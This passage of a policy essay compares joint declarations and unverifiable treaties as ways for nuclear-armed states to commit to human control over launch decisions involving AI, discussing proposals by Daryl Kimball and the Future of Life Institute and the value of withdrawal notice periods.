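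Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association takes a position closer to that of the Rome participants, whose conference he attended. In September 2026 he called for the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally to keeping effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, "through coordinated action or ideally a binding agreement". He also wants regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. States that in 2025 would not accept a voluntary request to publish their doctrines are unlikely to agree to the audits soon.

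The Future of Life Institute proposes a joint declaration by the five nuclear-weapon states, modeled on their 2022 statement against nuclear war. Officials could prepare it first, or the leaders could issue a short statement and leave the details to officials. In February 2025 the institute thought this achievable because the five had already made such statements singly or in small groups. Russia had not done so at that time, but it published its own version in 2026. All five have now made similar statements, though not jointly.

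### What a declaration can do, and what a treaty would add

A declaration is quick and easy to make. A government can use one to signal that it does not plan to automate its launch decisions, and diplomats, legislators and critics can quote it as a standard. Other governments can then adopt the standard, as Pakistan did when it accepted the three-state formula at a summit in Seoul. The signal is fairly weak if the government gives up nothing to send it. The 1991 promises were believable partly because the two armies started to move and destroy weapons within months.

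A later government can drop a declaration without asking anyone. After the US-China statement of 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* warned that Donald Trump might hold back from a formal agreement to gain leverage. Trump kept the principle of human control in US policy. Several presidents also kept the 1991 promises, but only by choice.

A declaration also leaves each side to decide what its words mean. The drafters can define their terms, and a single sentence in 1991 would have prevented the argument over "central storage", but there is no agreed way to answer questions that come up later. A treaty without inspections or a court would have much the same problem, because nobody could force the parties to settle a dispute over its meaning. But international law has rules for interpreting treaties, starting with the ordinary meaning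 of the words, so lawyers would at least have common ground for their arguments.

| | Joint declaration | Treaty without verification |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Weeks, if leaders want it | Months for a short text, then ratification |
| Sets a public standard | Yes | Yes, with more reputation at stake |
| Binds the next government | No | Yes, until it withdraws |
| Settles disputed meanings | Only those the drafters foresee | Little better, unless it names someone to decide |
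| Detects secret cheating | No | No |

A treaty therefore adds most in the third row. Even there, the protection can end, because parties to the biological convention may leave it if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. They must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and explain their reasons.

For nuclear command, the notice period could be the most useful clause in a treaty that nobody can verify. A president who panicked in a crisis and wanted to connect the warning system directly to the missiles could cancel a unilateral pledge that evening. Under a treaty with a three-month notice period, he would have to wait or order his officers to break the law, and some of them might refuse. The clause would not stop a government that cheats from the start, as the Soviet Union did when it set up Biopreparat two years before the Biological Weapons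 Convention came into force.
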